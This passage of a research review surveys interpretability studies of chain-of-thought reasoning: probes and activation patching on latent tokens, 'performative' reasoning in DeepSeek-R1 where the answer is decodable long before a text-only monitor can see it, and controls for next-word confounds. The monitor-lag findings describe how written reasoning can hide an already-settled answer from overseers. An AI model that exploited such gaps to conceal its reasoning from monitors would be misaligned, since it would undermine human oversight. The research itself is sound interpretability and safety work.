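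The logit lens showed s₂ at all six latent tokens, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, and linear probes decoded it almost perfectly. Two interventions gave more varied results. In the first, the researchers let the answer position read only one of the positions occupied by the latent tokens and the markers around them. In the second, they replaced the state at one position with the state from a question with the same x₃ but a different s₂.

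| Position | Accuracy when the answer position reads only this one | Swaps that produce the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 4.9% | 90.1% |
| Latent token 1 | 87% | 80.1% |
| Latent token 2 | 97% | 71.5% |
| Latent token 5 | 47% | 0.5% |
| Latent token 6 | 28% | 0% |
| End marker | 4% | 0% |

The two columns differ because they measure different things. A swap at the start marker works because every later latent token depends on the marker's state, although little information reaches the answer position directly from the marker. A swap at the fifth latent token fails because the first four still hold the original s₂. But the fifth also contains a usable copy, since accuracy is 47% when the others are unavailable. A probe alone would have made all six latent tokens look equally important.

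Probes detect s₂ at the start marker after the second layer, before the first latent token exists, so the latent tokens seem to carry s₂ forward more than they compute it. The swaps don't show whether the model computes s₂ at the marker or copies it from the position of x₂, which has access to both inputs.

The evidence about the last step is clearer. Liang and Pan corrupted x₃ and then restored the latent tokens from the original run, which recovered none of the answers. If those tokens had supplied a finished answer, restoring them should have brought it back. Restoring the answer position after the second layer recovered all of the answers. Together with the swaps, these results are good evidence that the model computes the final result at the answer position by combining s₂ from the latent tokens with x₃ from the question.

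### Where the step-by-step account fails

With three steps instead of two, s₂ was decodable early in the latent tokens and s₃ near the end marker, and patching showed the same order. Most training runs showed this pattern, though in some only s₃ appeared. With four or more steps, the latent tokens usually held only the last one or two intermediate values. This was still true of problems with 31 steps, even when Liang and Pan increased the number of latent tokens to 20, so the model didn't use the extra depth available to work through the whole chain.

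Their explanation is that the model can often skip the early steps. Modulo 50, multiplying by 25 gives either 0 or 25, depending only on whether the previous value was even or odd. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and lose some information about the previous value. The last three steps all preserve full information only about 7% of the time, so a model can often get the right answer by tracking the recent inputs and a rough summary of the rest.

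When the modulus is a prime such as 41, no step loses information and the answer depends on every input. Accuracy dropped sharply with prime moduli, and the late intermediate values disappeared from the latent tokens. Liang and Pan found the same difference in a second task built from arbitrary functions, where they could set how many of the functions mapped different values to the same output.

The model was very small and the tasks were artificial, but the result shows that latent tokens can hold values that the answer causally depends on. Zhang and colleagues found little sign of such dependence. The two findings are compatible because the studies used different training methods and Zhang's models could do their tasks without the latent tokens.

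### Reading the answer early in written reasoning

In written reasoning anyone can read the steps, so the question is whether the model needs them. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished piece of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS 120B:

- a probe on the model's activations so far
- forced answering, which cuts the reasoning off and makes the model answer at once
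- a monitor, another language model that reads only the text

On MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. Boppana and colleagues call the kind of reasoning seen on MMLU performative, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were undecided.

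The probe takes an average over positions with learned weights. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. The early answer can therefore be decoded from the text up to that point as a whole, but the result doesn't locate it at any one position.

DeepSeek-R1 mostly doesn't need the later tokens to get MMLU questions right, though this doesn't show that it computes nothing at them. When the researchers ended the reasoning as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the model's accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens.

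But evidence that later tokens are not needed for the answer does not show that the model does no computation at them. In one of the paper's examples, a question about Python syntax, the probe reached 90% confidence in option B, which fits Python 2. At step 38 the model generated text identifying the question as one about Python 3, and the answer in the text and the probe's prediction both changed. The early readout was a leading candidate that the later tokens corrected. More generally, backtracking and other changes of direction were less than half as frequent per step in responses where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 against 0.045).

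### Decision or next word?

An answer probe might also be detecting the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles in which the model discusses several candidates before choosing one. They trained two probes at the position just before the model named a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the final answer.

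| Model | Next candidate named | Final answer | Chance for the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

In Qwen, a probe's accuracy at predicting the final answer was at chance 16 tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion, and 85.7% one token before. A probe tested only at the later position would seem to have detected a decision.

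This probably doesn't explain the early answers in *Reasoning Theater*. When Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason at length about MMLU questions and used a probe that pools over positions, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the probe together, so it isn't clear which change reversed the result. Still, their control takes little work to add to any study that decodes answers from written reasoning.

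### When sub-answers form

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied problems that require several steps, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models wrote out each step before answering. The researchers trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable, and tested the probes on sums that were not in the training set.

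For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the written reasoning began read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9%. Accuracy for both reached 100% during the reasoning, for B around the point where the model writes "B = 5" and for A only at the end. Eight other models behaved similarly. Accuracy for a variable that the question defined but didn't need never rose above 44%, so the models don't seem to work out every value they could.

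These probes succeed just before the model writes the number, so they too may be detecting the next word. That matters less here, because a model about to write the right number after "B =" must have obtained it somehow. To help find the source, Kudo and colleagues replaced the states over one equation, four layers at a time, with states from a problem with different numbers. Replacing the states over "B = 2 + 3" in the written reasoning changed the value the model then gave for B, while replacing those over the same equation in the question had almost no effect. The final answer likewise depended mostly on the last few written steps.

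This is good evidence that the model causally uses the written steps. It also suggests that the model computes B while writing, instead of copying a value it worked out while reading the question. The second conclusion is less certain because the written reasoning repeats "2 + 3". Even if the model had worked out B while reading the question, it could also get B from the repeated "2 + 3", so patching the earlier value alone might change nothing.

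In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) took the output of attention heads at each token of a written reasoning text and inserted it at the answer position of a run without reasoning. Patching single heads had little effect, but patching a chosen set of heads together moved the output towards that of the run with reasoning. Setting those heads to zero cut accuracy with written reasoning from 65.6% to 0%, while setting randomly chosen heads to zero cut it to 37.5%.

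However, the study provides little evidence about position because it pools tokens by part of speech, counting a number in the first sentence together with one in the last. It also uses only 32 problems and a model with half a billion parameters.

### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether later reasoning affects the final answer, an experimenter would have to change the early answer and then let the model continue. Suppose a probe decodes B from the model's state after the first paragraph, and the model would also answer B if it had to stop there. The experimenter changes the state to represent C without changing the question, then runs the model twice from that point, once making it answer immediately and once letting it write the rest of its reasoning freely.

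| Immediate answer | Answer after full reasoning | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| B | Either | The change didn't work, so the experiment is uninformative |
| C | C | The later tokens pass on the early answer without correcting it |
| C | B | The later tokens work out the answer again |

The immediate answer is an essential check. Han and colleagues tried to steer their models in a related way, but the intervention failed its checks, so they drew no conclusion. The experimenter should also make random changes of the same size, since any disturbance might make the model rely on the question again.

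Work by Kyle Cox and colleagues comes close to this design. According to Han and colleagues, Cox's group decoded the answers that models reach before they begin to reason, and steered those answers by changing the activations. Kudo and colleagues note that the probe could read the early answer on tasks that need little more than recall, such as judging statements about sports, but performed poorly on a logic task. Later tokens may therefore pass on an early answer when the question is easy and produce the answer when it is hard.
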